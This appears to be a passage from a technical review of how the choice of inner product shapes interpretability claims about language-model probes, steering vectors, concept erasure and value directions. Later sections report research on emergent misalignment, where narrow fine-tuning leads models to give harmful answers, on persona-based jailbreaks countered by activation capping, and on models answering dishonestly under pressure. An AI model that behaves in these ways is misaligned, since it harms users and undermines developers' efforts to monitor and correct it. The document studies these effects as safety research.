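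Tests on Gemma-2-2B measured how well the learned features correlated with known concepts, with 1 as a perfect score. The largest gain was on artificial pairs with correlated concepts, where the proposed method scored 0.90 and an existing sparse autoencoder scored 0.58. On real data the advantage was often small. For refusal, the scores were 0.62 and 0.61. Unlike the theorem, the experiments used an L1 penalty instead of a count and allowed more features than there were varying concepts.

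Another way to fix the axes is to use what the network computes next. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that drops directions irrelevant to the computation and aligns the remaining axes with the singular vectors of the Jacobian between neighbouring layers. Whitening leaves only a rotation to choose, and the singular vectors determine it if the singular values are distinct. On small networks for modular addition and CIFAR-10, the new axes interacted more sparsely from layer to layer than principal components did, but on language models the method brought no substantial improvement.

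### Is sparsity a hypothesis or a convention?

The best defence of sparsity is that it can be tested, unlike an inner product chosen by convention, which makes no predictions. If a network builds its vectors from a few features at a time, dictionaries of different sizes, trained on different texts, should share features. Peng and colleagues found that they do, to a considerable extent, and the collapse in random networks also supports this view. The evidence is strongest for common features.

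Critics can reply that researchers still choose the penalty, the dictionary size and the norm. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the space, not a list of the features a model truly uses. Agreement between seeds doesn't address the critics' objection, because all the runs share the same settings. Agreement between dictionaries of different sizes addresses part of it, but those runs still share a Euclidean loss. A better test would be to train dictionaries under several norms and compare when their features activate, which doesn't require an inner product.

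## Which findings hold under every inner product?

Many findings about feature directions combine claims that depend on the inner product with claims that don't. For example, whether a sparse dictionary fits the data exactly doesn't depend on the inner product, but the loss that researchers minimise to find the dictionary does. To separate the two kinds of claim, we can apply an invertible matrix A to the internal vectors, adjust the rest of the network so that its output stays the same, and check which claims are still true.

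### An audit of common measurements

Yao and colleagues looked for the largest family of coordinate changes that leaves each commonly reported quantity unchanged.

| Coordinate changes that leave the quantity alone | Quantities | What they presuppose |
|---|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map | rank, span, the dimension in which two subspaces intersect, canonical correlation | no inner product |
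| Rotations, reflections and uniform scaling | cosines, principal components, nearest neighbours | an inner product, up to scale |
| Rotations and reflections | lengths, distances, steering strengths, reconstruction error | an inner product with a fixed scale |
| Reordering axes and flipping their signs | sparsity of individual coordinates | a basis |

For example, an invertible map can squash a circle of the days of the week into a thin ellipse and may change which day is nearest to Monday. But the seven days still lie in one plane, in the same order around the curve.

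Canonical correlation compares two sets of internal vectors, such as those of two models processing the same texts. It finds one probe for each set so that the two probes' outputs correlate as strongly as possible. A change of coordinates changes the probes but not their outputs, so the correlation stays the same.

Steering strengths are less robust than cosines because they also depend on units. Contrastive activation addition, a common steering method, scales its vectors for different behaviours to the same length but doesn't adjust for the growth of the residual stream from layer to layer. An earlier method, activation addition, doesn't rescale its vectors, so a coefficient of 2 doesn't represent the same steering strength in both methods.

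A multi-step analysis can lose invariance at any step. SVCCA, a method for comparing networks, ends with canonical correlation, which is invariant, but first keeps only the leading principal components. Those components depend on the inner product, so the final correlations do too.

As an earlier section showed, cosines between queries or between keys do not describe the function the model computes, because the architecture allows queries and keys to be stretched in ways that leave that function unchanged.

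### Which methods find the same direction in any coordinates?

If the internal vectors change from h to Ah, a method for finding displacements should return Aδ instead of δ. A method for finding probes should return A⁻ᵀw instead of w, so that the readings stay the same.

An example from Haufe and colleagues shows which methods find the same direction after a change of units. It has two classes measured on two channels, with means μ₁ = (1.5, 0) and μ₀ = (−1.5, 0). Within each class, the covariance Σ has rows (1.02, −0.30) and (−0.30, 0.15). Suppose someone changes the units of the second channel, finds a direction, and converts it back to the original units. The table gives the resulting directions, scaled so that the first entry is 1.

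| Method | Second channel divided by 10 | Original units | Second channel multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, μ₁ − μ₀ | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Linear discriminant analysis, Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Ridge-penalised probe, (Σ + 0.1 I)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀) | (1, 0.03) | (1, 1.20) | (1, 1.99) |
| First principal component of all the data | (1, −0.09) | (1, −0.10) | (1, −0.42) |

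The difference of means passes because the average of Ah is A times the average of h. Linear discriminant analysis, which finds the probe that best separates two classes with the same covariance, passes because Σ becomes AΣAᵀ:

(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹A(μ₁ − μ₀) = A⁻ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

A linear probe fitted without a penalty, by least squares or logistic regression, also keeps the same outputs if the best probe is unique. When an invertible matrix A changes each activation x to Ax, the probe A⁻ᵀw gives the same output on Ax as w gave on x. The loss depends on the probe only through these outputs, so if w was the best probe before the change, A⁻ᵀw is the best probe after it.

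A ridge penalty adds λwᵀw to the loss for a probe w. If an invertible matrix A changes the coordinates from x to Ax, the probe A⁻ᵀw makes the same predictions as w did, but its penalty is λwᵀA⁻¹A⁻ᵀw. This equals the original penalty for every w only if A is a rotation or a reflection, so the probe that minimises the total loss depends on the coordinates. Principal components also depend on the coordinates, because they maximise variance among vectors of length one, and A changes which vectors have length one.

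Dropping the penalty often doesn't make a probe independent of the inner product. A language model's internal vectors have thousands of dimensions, and researchers often have fewer labelled examples than that. Many probes then separate the classes perfectly, and training moves logistic regression towards the one with the widest margin, measured in Euclidean distance. Σ also has no inverse then, so linear discriminant analysis needs an added term like λI, which depends on the inner product too.

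The ridge formula gives the discriminant probe when λ is very small and the difference of means when λ is very large. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* varied λ to move gradually between the two. The average variance per dimension was about 0.01 in the Llama model it studied and 4,000 to 7,000 in the Gemma model, so a λ that is a huge penalty in the Llama model would be negligible in the Gemma model. Expressing λ as a multiple of this average corrects for the overall scale, but not for stretching only some of the axes.

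For sentiment, a direction partway along this range steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the difference of means, with side effects on unrelated text held equal. The gain shrank or disappeared when the texts used to find directions matched those used for steering. An intermediate direction like this transforms neither as a probe nor as a displacement, so the same procedure could find a different direction in other coordinates.

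The paper also moved directions between models. It fitted one linear map from model A's internal vectors to model B's, and another from B's to A's. It used the first map to carry displacements from A to B, and the transpose of the second to carry probes. Probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance, while the difference of means kept a smaller share of its steering effect in 11 of 12 pairs of models. But by the criteria set in advance, nine of the twelve comparisons were inconclusive.

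### The data's covariance as a converter

The discriminant formula w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀) turns a displacement into a probe, with Σ⁻¹ in the role of M. Haufe and colleagues' formula for a probe's pattern goes in the opposite direction:

a = Σₓw / Var(wᵀx)

where Σₓ is the covariance of all the data, with both classes together. In the example, this turns the probe (1, 2) back into the pattern (1, 0). Probe and pattern generally match without conversion only if the channels are uncorrelated and have equal variances.

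Both conversions give consistent results in any coordinates, but they depend on the data. Suppose new data have the same class means but the opposite correlation between the channels, so the off-diagonal entries of Σ are 0.30 instead of −0.30. The difference of means is still (3, 0), but the discriminant probe changes from (1, 2) to (1, −2). If the noise is Gaussian, the old probe classifies 99% of the old data correctly but only 81% of the new data. The difference of means, used as a probe without conversion, classifies 93% of each dataset correctly.

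Marks and Tegmark (2023) made a similar trade-off in *The Geometry of Truth*, where they looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones in LLaMA-2 models. Their "mass-mean probe" is the difference between the average internal vectors of true and false statements. They multiplied this difference by Σ⁻¹ when the test statements came from the same dataset as the training statements, but not when they came from other datasets. Leaving out Σ⁻¹ amounts to using the identity matrix, which makes the inner product depend on the coordinates instead of the data.

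They then added each method's direction to the model's internal vectors to make the model treat false statements as true, and subtracted the direction to do the reverse. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model treated false statements as it normally treats true ones, or vice versa. In one test, they found the directions from statements about cities and applied them to Spanish translations. For making the model treat false statements as true, the difference of means scored 0.77 in the 13-billion-parameter model and logistic regression scored 0.13. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were 0.58 and 0.55. Across all training sets, the difference of means had the larger effect in 17 of 20 comparisons with logistic regression, although the two methods classified statements about equally well.

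Part of that gap may come from the length of the added vectors. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it to the average activation for false statements would give the same probe output as the average activation for true ones. For logistic regression, the scaled vector is the orthogonal projection of the difference of means onto the probe's weights, so it is never longer than the difference of means. If the cosine between the two were 0.3, it would be 30% as long. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* makes a fairer comparison, with equal side effects, and directions close to the difference of means also did better there, for both truthfulness and sentiment.

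The difference of means is also more stable than the probes' weights. Mehrafarin and Konstas fitted each of their 150 probes five times on overlapping sets of questions and compared the two least similar versions. The median cosine between them was 0.82 in one model and 0.84 in the other for the weights, and 0.99 in both models for the difference of means.

### Erasing a concept without choosing a norm

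Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, found the smallest change to a set of vectors that prevents linear predictors from recovering a concept, and this change is the same for every inner product. The usual method of removing a concept is an orthogonal projection, which depends on the inner product.

"LEACE: Perfect linear concept erasure in closed form" proves that if all classes have the same mean, no linear predictor can beat the best constant guess under any convex loss. It also proves the converse. The first direction has a short proof. A linear predictor's average output on a class equals its output at the class mean. By convexity, its average loss on the class is at least the loss of that average output. If the means are equal, the average output is the same for every class, so always guessing that output does at least as well as the predictor.

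Suppose there are two classes, and let Δ = μ₁ − μ₀. An eraser that replaces x by Px + b changes the difference of means from Δ to PΔ, so it has to satisfy PΔ = 0. This fixes which direction the eraser removes but not where it sends everything else, and many matrices P qualify. An orthogonal projection is one of them. The eraser LEACE is

r(x) = x − [wᵀ(x − μ) / wᵀΔ] Δ, with w = Σₓ⁻¹Δ

where μ is the overall mean. It reads the concept with the discriminant probe and subtracts the corresponding amount of the displacement Δ, so the probe and the displacement each do their own job.

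To see why M doesn't matter, set the mean to zero and call the part that LEACE removes E₀x, where E₀ = Δwᵀ / wᵀΔ. Any other linear eraser removes E₀x + Fx for some matrix F with FΔ = 0, since it too has to remove all of Δ. The covariance between the two parts is

E₀ΣₓFᵀ = Δ(FΣₓw)ᵀ / wᵀΔ = Δ(FΔ)ᵀ / wᵀΔ = 0

because Σₓw = Δ. The parts are uncorrelated, so the mean squared size of the change is

E[(E₀x)ᵀM(E₀x)] + E[(Fx)ᵀM(Fx)]

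Whatever M is, the second term is never negative, so F = 0 gives the smallest change. Belrose and colleagues prove the general theorem, which also covers more than two classes. One of their proofs rotates the axes to make M diagonal, which splits the problem into a separate least-squares problem for each coordinate. M then only multiplies each problem's objective by a positive number, which doesn't change the solution.

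In one example, x₁ and the concept z are independent and each equals 1 or −1 at random, while x₂ = x₁ + z. Orthogonal projection sets x₂ to zero, which gives a mean squared change of 2. LEACE replaces x₂ with x₁, which gives a mean squared change of 1 and keeps more of the original information. Both changes lie along the second axis, so the mean squared change from orthogonal projection is twice that from LEACE under any inner product.

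The difference matters in real models. Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA-7B. The model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL, a method based on orthogonal projection. Removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. Someone who had used only SAL would have overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech. (SAL also doesn't preserve the mean, so the choice of projection may not explain the whole gap.)

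The theorem covers only a single M for the whole space, whereas the Fisher metric changes from point to point. The result also depends on the data used to calculate Σₓ and Δ. LEACE can also lengthen vectors, and when Belrose and colleagues applied it at every layer, the internal states of some models grew without bound. They fixed this by mixing LEACE with an orthogonal projection whenever LEACE increased the total variance, so in practice the method again depended on the ordinary inner product.

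The guarantee is also limited because it covers convex losses but not accuracy. Suppose a feature equals −1 for 90% of one class and 9 for the other 10%. In the second class, it equals 1 for 90% and −9 for 10%. Both classes have a mean of zero, but the sign of the feature identifies the class 90% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about AUROC, which measures how well a score ranks one class above another. The paper also distinguishes erasing a concept overall from erasing it within each category of a task. For example, men's and women's biographies can have the same average vector overall but different averages among nurses.

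### When a feature's probe and direction are nearly orthogonal

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, each feature has a representation vector aᵢ, which the model adds to its internal state when the feature is active, and a probe bᵢ, which reads the feature's value. The probes work if each bᵢᵀaᵢ is close to 1 and the products bᵢᵀaⱼ for different features are close to 0. Each product applies a probe to a representation vector, which requires no inner product. The paper proves that about k² log m dimensions are enough to store m features and read them with linear probes if at most k are active at once.

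The paper also proves that aᵢ and bᵢ can be almost orthogonal in such a model. Start with nearly orthogonal vectors of length one, consisting of cᵢ for each feature and two extra vectors a* and b*. Then let

aᵢ = cᵢ + λa* and bᵢ = cᵢ + λb*

The extra parts hardly affect the readings, because a* and b* are nearly orthogonal to each other and to every cᵢ. But with λ = 3, the cosine between a feature's own probe and representation vector is only about 0.1, while the cosine between the representation vectors of any two features is about 0.9. The probes separate the features accurately, but someone who compared cosines would conclude that all the features are nearly the same.

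A second result rules this out if the vectors are short. If every aᵢ and bᵢ has length at most γ and the readings are accurate to within ε, the cosine between aᵢ and bᵢ is at least (1 − ε)/γ². When γ = 1 and ε is small, each feature's two vectors are nearly identical and different features are nearly orthogonal. In the example above, both vectors have length √10, so the bound is about 0.1, which the example attains.

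The limit on length therefore matters a great deal, and it depends on the inner product. Suppose a* and b* are exactly orthogonal to each other and to every cᵢ. Shrinking the axis along a* by a factor of 10 and stretching the one along b* by the same factor changes no reading, because the probes transform in the opposite way. But it reduces λ from 3 to 0.3 for both sets of vectors, so the cosine between a feature's probe and representation vector rises to 0.92, and the cosine between two features' representation vectors falls to 0.08. If the representation vectors are linearly independent and the readings are exact, some inner product always makes each feature's probe and representation vector coincide.

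There may be good reasons to limit a probe's length in the original coordinates. For example, if the internal state contains noise of the same size in every direction, a probe's error is proportional to its length, so long probes are unreliable. In that case, the noise justifies using the ordinary inner product.

Sparse autoencoders store both kinds of vector, with probes in the encoder and representation vectors in the decoder. According to the paper, researchers have been unsure which of the two gives a feature's true direction. The two describe different things, so neither needs to be the true one. The bound guarantees that encoder and decoder vectors align only when both are short, so the usual practice of fixing the length of the decoder's vectors doesn't force them to align.

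### What a claim without an inner product can say

Without an inner product, we can still say whether adding the displacement for gender changes the output of the probe for language, and whether two sets of displacements span the same subspace. But we can't say that two concepts have similar directions, or that a direction contains "mostly" one concept.

Whether two directions are approximately parallel depends on the choice of coordinates. In the four-word example, the steps from "king" to "queen" and from "roi" to "reine" are exactly parallel, so they stay parallel in any coordinates. If we move "reine" from (3, 1) to (3, 1.01), the steps become (2, 0) and (2, 0.01), which are parallel for most purposes. But if we then multiply the second coordinate by 1,000, the second step becomes (2, 10) and the cosine between the steps falls to 0.20. Word pairs in real models are never exactly parallel,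 so even the oldest evidence for linear representations depends on some measure of distance.

Rank has the same problem, because a little noise makes almost any set of vectors span as many dimensions as it can. Yao and colleagues cite a more general result by Kornblith and colleagues. A similarity measure that is unchanged by every invertible linear map can't distinguish two networks if the inputs' vectors are linearly independent in each. Linear independence requires at least as many dimensions as inputs. For example, if 1,000 sentences have linearly independent vectors in 4,096 dimensions, such a measure would give a trained model and a random one the same score.

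We can make an approximate claim without choosing an inner product by measuring the error by its effect on the logits. Moving "reine" by 0.01 in the second coordinate changes its logit by 0.01 times the second coordinate of the context vector. If we multiply the second coordinate of every word by 1,000, the move becomes 10, but the second coordinate of the context vector is divided by 1,000, so the change in the logit stays the same. We can average the square of this change over contexts from ordinary text and call the misalignment small if the average is small. The claim then holds in any coordinates, but only for those contexts.

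## Do these choices settle where a model's values or goals lie?

Besides directions for a word's gender or language, researchers look for directions that represent a model's honesty, character traits or willingness to cause harm, partly in the hope of monitoring or correcting these properties. The phrase "value direction" can mean a probe that reads the value, a displacement that changes the model's behavior when added, or a direction whose removal stops that behavior. Removal by orthogonal projection always requires an inner product, but reading and adding require one only if a probe is converted into a displacement.

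### Removing a value

A probe for honesty might predict whether a model is about to lie, but it might also respond to a liar in a story. Shifting activations along the probe's direction might make answers more honest only by making them more cautious. Removing the direction seems to give stronger evidence, because we can see what the model does without it, but the result can depend on the choice of inner product M.

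In a made-up example, a model's internal state is (2, 1) and the direction (1, 0) represents honesty. Under the ordinary inner product, the state's component along (1, 0) is (2, 0), so removing it leaves (0, 1). If the inner product is instead defined by the matrix M with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 5), the component is (1, 0), and removing it leaves (1, 1). The model's behavior after the removal depends on how its later layers read honesty. The table gives two possible probes.

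| | State | Reading of the probe (1, 0) | Reading of the probe (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| After removal with the ordinary inner product | (0, 1) | 0 | −1 |
| After removal with M | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |

If the later layers use (1, 0), the ordinary projection reduces the reading to zero, but the other projection only halves it. If they use (1, −1), the ordinary projection turns an honest reading into an equally strong dishonest one.

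Both projections erase the same distinctions, because each makes any two states that differ by a multiple of (1, 0) identical. Suppose (1, 0) is the difference between the average honest state and the average dishonest state. Then both projections make the two averages equal. *LEACE* gives this as the condition for hiding the label from linear predictors, whatever the inner product. The choice of M may still affect whether the model stops acting honestly, because M determines where the projected states end up, and later layers respond to that.

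### Honesty and character traits

Many studies only add directions to a model's states. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) examined 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b using persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. To compute a persona vector, researchers prompt a model to show a trait in some responses and avoid it in others, average the residual-stream states over each set, and take the difference between the averages. Zeng and colleagues added up to 2.5 times this difference to the model's states, and a judge model scored the trait in the resulting text from 0 to 100.

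None of these steps requires an inner product. The formula also does not rescale the difference to a fixed length, so a coefficient of 2.5 produces the same intervention in any coordinates.

Zeng and colleagues called a trait "natural" if it scored at least 70 without steering and gained at most 10 points with steering. They called it "steerable" if it started below 70 and gained at least 10. In Qwen3-8B, 16 of 19 general traits were steerable. All nine traits concerning work as an agent, including "ethical", were natural in both Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, where steering raised their scores by an average of 3.8 and 2.4 points, respectively.

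Adding vectors gives the least information about the traits a model already has, which are the best candidates for its values. If adding a vector for "ethical" barely raises a score that is already high, the vector could cause the model's ethical conduct or have nothing to do with it. One would have to subtract or remove the vector to find out.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) measured honesty with MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. Llama-3.3-70B answered honestly in 53.6% of cases without steering and in 75.5% to 81.2% with it, depending on the method. This comparison only counts answers, so it needs no inner product, regardless of which one was used to build the steering vectors. It shows that steering can make the model more honest, but the model's honesty without steering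 may come from something other than the directions these vectors represent.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (*The Assistant Axis*, 2026) studied a chat model's default character as a whole. They had three models answer questions in 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and demon, and averaged the internal states for each role. Their axis is the average state of the default assistant minus the mean of the role averages. This axis doesn't depend on the inner product, but the first principal component of the role averages, which they also calculated, does. In the middle layer of every model, the two directions were less than 45 degrees apart (cosine above 0.71), and they worked equally well in interventions.

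The main intervention, activation capping, does use an inner product. If a state h has too low a projection onto the axis v, capping raises the projection to a threshold τ:

h ← h − v · min(vᵀh − τ, 0)

Here v is both the probe and the displacement, which amounts to choosing the identity matrix as M. With another M, the probe would be Mv. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on persona-based jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's training by giving it a harmful role), without lowering scores on four ability tests. That result holds for this procedure whether or not the ordinary inner product has any deeper significance.

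The axis is not simply a direction for good values, though. A state's projection onto it correlated only moderately with harmful answers in the next turn (0.39 to 0.52). The angel and demon roles lay about equally far from the assistant, but the model gave harmful answers more often when playing the demon.

### Misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for its source in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any such fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model the same response after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and one as cautious. Nadaf then collected the differences between the resulting states in four subject areas and found their main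 directions by singular value decomposition. Both this step and the later projection use the ordinary inner product.

| Intervention | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Project the subspace out of the states throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% misaligned answers | 27.7% without projection, 27.5% with a random subspace |
| Add it to the original model | up to 45.4% misaligned answers | none with a random vector |
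| Project it out of the fine-tuned model while it answers | 36% of the misalignment disappears | no reduction with a random subspace |
| Project it out of the weight gradient | 26.6% misaligned answers | 26.7% without projection |

So even with the inner product fixed, where the misalignment seems to lie depends on when one removes the subspace. Removing it during training stopped misalignment from forming, but removing it afterwards left almost two thirds of the misalignment in place. Nadaf also cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt that pushed states away from a persona direction during training instead of projecting the direction out. This raised misalignment from 24% to 51%.

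The projection during training may also have removed something more general than misalignment. The fine-tuned model's score for giving the bad advice it was trained on fell from 0.902 to zero. That score comes from the same alignment ratings as the main result, so it is not independent evidence. Nadaf did not test whether the model could still represent any bad character.

The random controls also depend on an inner product, because "a random direction of the same length" is undefined without one. Nadaf matched the number of dimensions but not the share of the residual stream that the removed subspace carried. Random directions chosen in whitened coordinates and converted back would favour directions in which the states vary a lot, and might be a stricter control.

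*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) found cosines of 0.70 to 0.81 between harmful-behaviour directions in models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, legal material and security material. Cosines between the directions for how the models assess themselves varied much more, from 0.13 to 0.89. Such comparisons require an inner product and coordinates that the models share. Models fine-tuned from the same base plausibly share coordinates, since Sweeney found that they keep nearly all their coordinates in place.

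High similarity also does not necessarily mean a shared value. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) averages the difference between aligned and misaligned responses over 50 pairs, and warns that the resulting direction may also encode content or style. Nadaf reduced this problem by keeping the response text identical.

### A circle of human values

The angles between value vectors matter most in *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026), which starts from Schwartz's theory of basic human values. The theory places compatible values next to each other on a circle and conflicting ones on opposite sides. With 20 values, it gives two values k steps apart a cosine of cos(18k°). Abootorabi and colleagues made a steering vector for each value, subtracted the average of all 20 from each, and compared the ordinary cosines between the resulting vectors with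 the theoretical ones.

In Qwen3.5-9B-Base, the rank correlation was 0.46 for differences of means and 0.51 for a variant that uses sparse autoencoder features. Three methods that derive the vector from the desired answers steered the target value about as well, but their correlations were only 0.03 to 0.12. All the correlations were lower in the instruction-tuned version of the model.

This contrast depends on the inner product. If a method's 20 vectors are linearly independent, some inner product makes their cosines correlate perfectly with the theoretical ones. The theoretical cosines are those of 20 evenly spaced vectors that sum to zero. The centred steering vectors also sum to zero, so a linear map can send them to vectors whose cosines are exactly proportional to the theoretical ones. Another inner product could make the differences of means fit the theory poorly.

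Behavioural evidence gives some support to the ordinary inner product. Abootorabi and colleagues steered towards each value and measured the effect on the 19 others, which requires no inner product. Methods whose vectors fitted the circle also tended to strengthen compatible values and weaken opposing ones. Across all methods and two models, fit to the circle predicted this pattern better than success on the target value did, though the difference in rank correlation was only 0.06 on one measure and 0.18 on another. However, they compared ways of finding vectors, not inner products, so a whitened cosine or one based on the Fisher metric might have predicted the side effects better or worse.

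### Different vectors with similar effects

If several different vectors make a model equally honest, successful steering cannot show which of them represents honesty. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that this is the normal situation. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the state at some layer. If Jv₀ = 0 for every prompt, then

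J(v + v₀) = Jv

so to first order, v and v + v₀ have the same effect on the outputs. Vectors like v₀ make up the null space of J.

The argument doesn't require an inner product, but it does require an exact null space, which may not exist. J has a row for every token and a column for each of the d dimensions. Because vocabularies are much larger than d, J can have full rank, in which case only the zero vector has no effect.

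Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the size of the null space from the covariance of internal states on 200 prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, whose internal states have 4,096 dimensions, the covariance had an effective rank of 57 to 63. But covariance measures how the states vary, not which displacements affect the logits. Two hundred states can vary in at most 199 directions around their mean, so this method would give a large "null space" for any network of that width. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check whether their estimated null space coincides with the null space of J.

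Their own measurements suggest that random vectors orthogonal to v affect the logits substantially. Adding one of the same length as v moved the logits 54% to 105% as far as steering with v did. They emphasise that this movement is only 47% to 73% as large as the change from replacing v with a random vector. But that replacement both removes v's effect and adds the random vector's. If the two vectors move the logits equally far in orthogonal directions, Pythagoras' theorem gives a ratio of 1/√2, or about 71%, even without a null space. All five ratios for Qwen2.5-3B lie between 67% and 73%.

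An approximate null space is more plausible, since *FishBack* found that only a small share of directions has much influence on the next token. But a direction is approximately null only if its effect is small relative to its length, so this weaker claim does depend on an inner product.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared two ways of finding a vector for each of five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. One vector was the difference of means over 50 pairs of prompts, and the other was the first principal component of the states. The cosine between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to +0.32 across the two models, but the trait scores they produced differed by at most about 0.25 standard deviations.

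This is good evidence only if both vectors had a strong effect, which the reported effect sizes do not show. They compare one set of steered texts with another, not with unsteered text, and two vectors that do nothing also have similar effects. The principal components give a reason to suspect weak steering. Their sign is arbitrary, and for small steps, reversing a vector reverses its effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath apparently did not match the signs, since the cosine is negative in three of the ten cases. If the vectors had worked well, some components should have pushed the trait the wrong way and produced a large difference.

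In these experiments, "orthogonal" means orthogonal under the ordinary dot product. Requiring it makes little difference to the test, because a random vector in thousands of dimensions is nearly orthogonal to v anyway.

Other studies support the general idea better. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025, master's thesis) used seven types of prompt to find steering vectors for 36 sets of questions about a chat model's behaviour and personality. Vectors for the same behaviour pointed in clearly different directions but performed similarly overall, and they tended to do well or badly on the same behaviours. The best direction can also vary with context. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) calculated the locally effective direction for the same concept in different contexts. These directions were nearly orthogonal in early layers, and in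 most of the models their cosines were still below 0.2 in later layers.

But additional behavioural tests can distinguish some of these vectors. The methods that Abootorabi and colleagues compared steered a single value about equally well but had different effects on the other 19 values.

### Orthogonal directions can still interact

Orthogonal value vectors do not necessarily have independent effects. To first order, a displacement δ₁ for one value changes a second value by w₂ᵀδ₁, where w₂ is the probe through which the later layers read the second value. The angle between δ₁ and the second value's displacement, δ₂, determines this effect only if M correctly converts δ₂ into w₂. Later layers are also non-linear, so two interventions can combine in ways that no angle predicts.

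*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) defines a stricter condition than orthogonality, under which removing one direction must not change how strongly the model represents the other. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) proves that projections onto orthogonal concept vectors need not be statistically independent. The angle between two directions can also vary by layer. In *ORBIT* (2026), the same pair of attributes ranged from nearly orthogonal in some layers to strongly opposed in others.

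Near-orthogonality can still help limit the side effects of an intervention, and *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) gives theoretical conditions under which it does. *PERSONA* (2026) tested steering with a set of nearly orthogonal trait vectors. Steering towards "nervous" also made the model more careless, but this side effect was only 18% as large as the main effect.

### Has the arbitrary choice only moved?

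A model's outputs do not determine M, so any principle for choosing M needs some further input. A sceptic can argue that this input is just as arbitrary as choosing M directly. The table lists the inputs and what each would involve for honesty.

| Principle | Input | What one has to decide about honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Causal inner product | a list of separable concepts and a vocabulary | whether honesty can vary independently of harmlessness |
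| Fisher metric | a set of outputs and contexts | whether to look at the next word or a whole conversation, and in which situations |
| Sparse dictionary | a penalty, a size and a norm | whether honesty about facts and honesty about oneself may count as separate features |
| Angles between stored vectors | one training run | whether another run would give similar angles |

The sceptic's case is strongest for the causal inner product, because it takes as input which concepts are separable, and that is part of what we want to find out. Honesty and harmlessness can vary independently in text, since someone can truthfully explain how to make a weapon or tell a harmless lie. That is enough to make the two concepts separable under Park and colleagues' definition. But people who ask where a model's values lie often want to know whether a single disposition produces both honest and harmless conduct.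 Emergent misalignment makes this a serious possibility, since training on one narrow fault can change a model's conduct in many other areas.

Suppose the gender and language directions in the four-word example stood for honesty and harmlessness instead. Two researchers studying the same model might then disagree. One who used the ordinary inner product might conclude that the two values largely overlap, and one who used the causal inner product might conclude that they are independent. But the second researcher would have assumed that independence at the start.

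This argument shows that every principle needs an input, but not that all inputs are equally arbitrary. Yao and colleagues discuss a related objection, that naming the inner product merely relabels an assumption. They reply that naming it makes a disagreement precise, because people can then ask which inner product supports a claim of orthogonality. How much this helps with values depends on whether that question can be answered.

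### Treating the input as a hypothesis

One way to avoid circular reasoning is to test the assumption that honesty and harmlessness are separable inside a model. If they are, some displacement of the model's activations should change its honesty across a wide range of prompts without changing how often it helps with harmful requests. Researchers can measure both effects in the model's answers without choosing an inner product. If many serious attempts to find such a displacement failed, they would have a reason to stop treating the two values as separable.

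Success would show only that an outside intervention can control the two values separately. The unsteered model could still have one disposition that normally affects both.

We can also test whether any inner product describes the way values affect each other. Suppose some M converts each value's displacement uᵢ into the probe through which the model reads that value. The effect of steering towards value i on value j is then

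Tᵢⱼ = aᵢbⱼ uᵢᵀMuⱼ

where aᵢ allows for the strength of the steering and bⱼ for the sensitivity of the test. Because M is symmetric, any three values must satisfy

T₁₂T₂₃T₃₁ = T₁₃T₃₂T₂₁

The factors a and b are the same on both sides, and so are the inner products. Effects also cannot run in only one direction. If steering towards honesty makes a model more cautious, but steering towards caution leaves its honesty unchanged, no choice of M can account for both results. Abootorabi and colleagues measured effects for all 380 ordered pairs of their 20 values, the kind of data this test needs. The test would work best for small interventions, where effects are roughly linear.

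### Letting the purpose decide

The purpose of an inquiry can also determine which inputs to use. A company that wants to make its customer-service model more honest while changing little else has good reason to average the Fisher metric over customer conversations. Lu and colleagues similarly chose the threshold and layers for activation capping by weighing harmful responses against scores on ability tests.

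Different purposes call for different directions. Detecting lies requires a probe that predicts them in new situations, while preventing them requires a displacement. Two people who both need a displacement may still need different ones. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) extracts one vector for a value the model expresses on its own and another for the same value expressed when a prompt asks for it. A developer worried about the model's default conduct would want the unprompted vector, and one testing whether the model can follow instructions about values would want the prompted vector.

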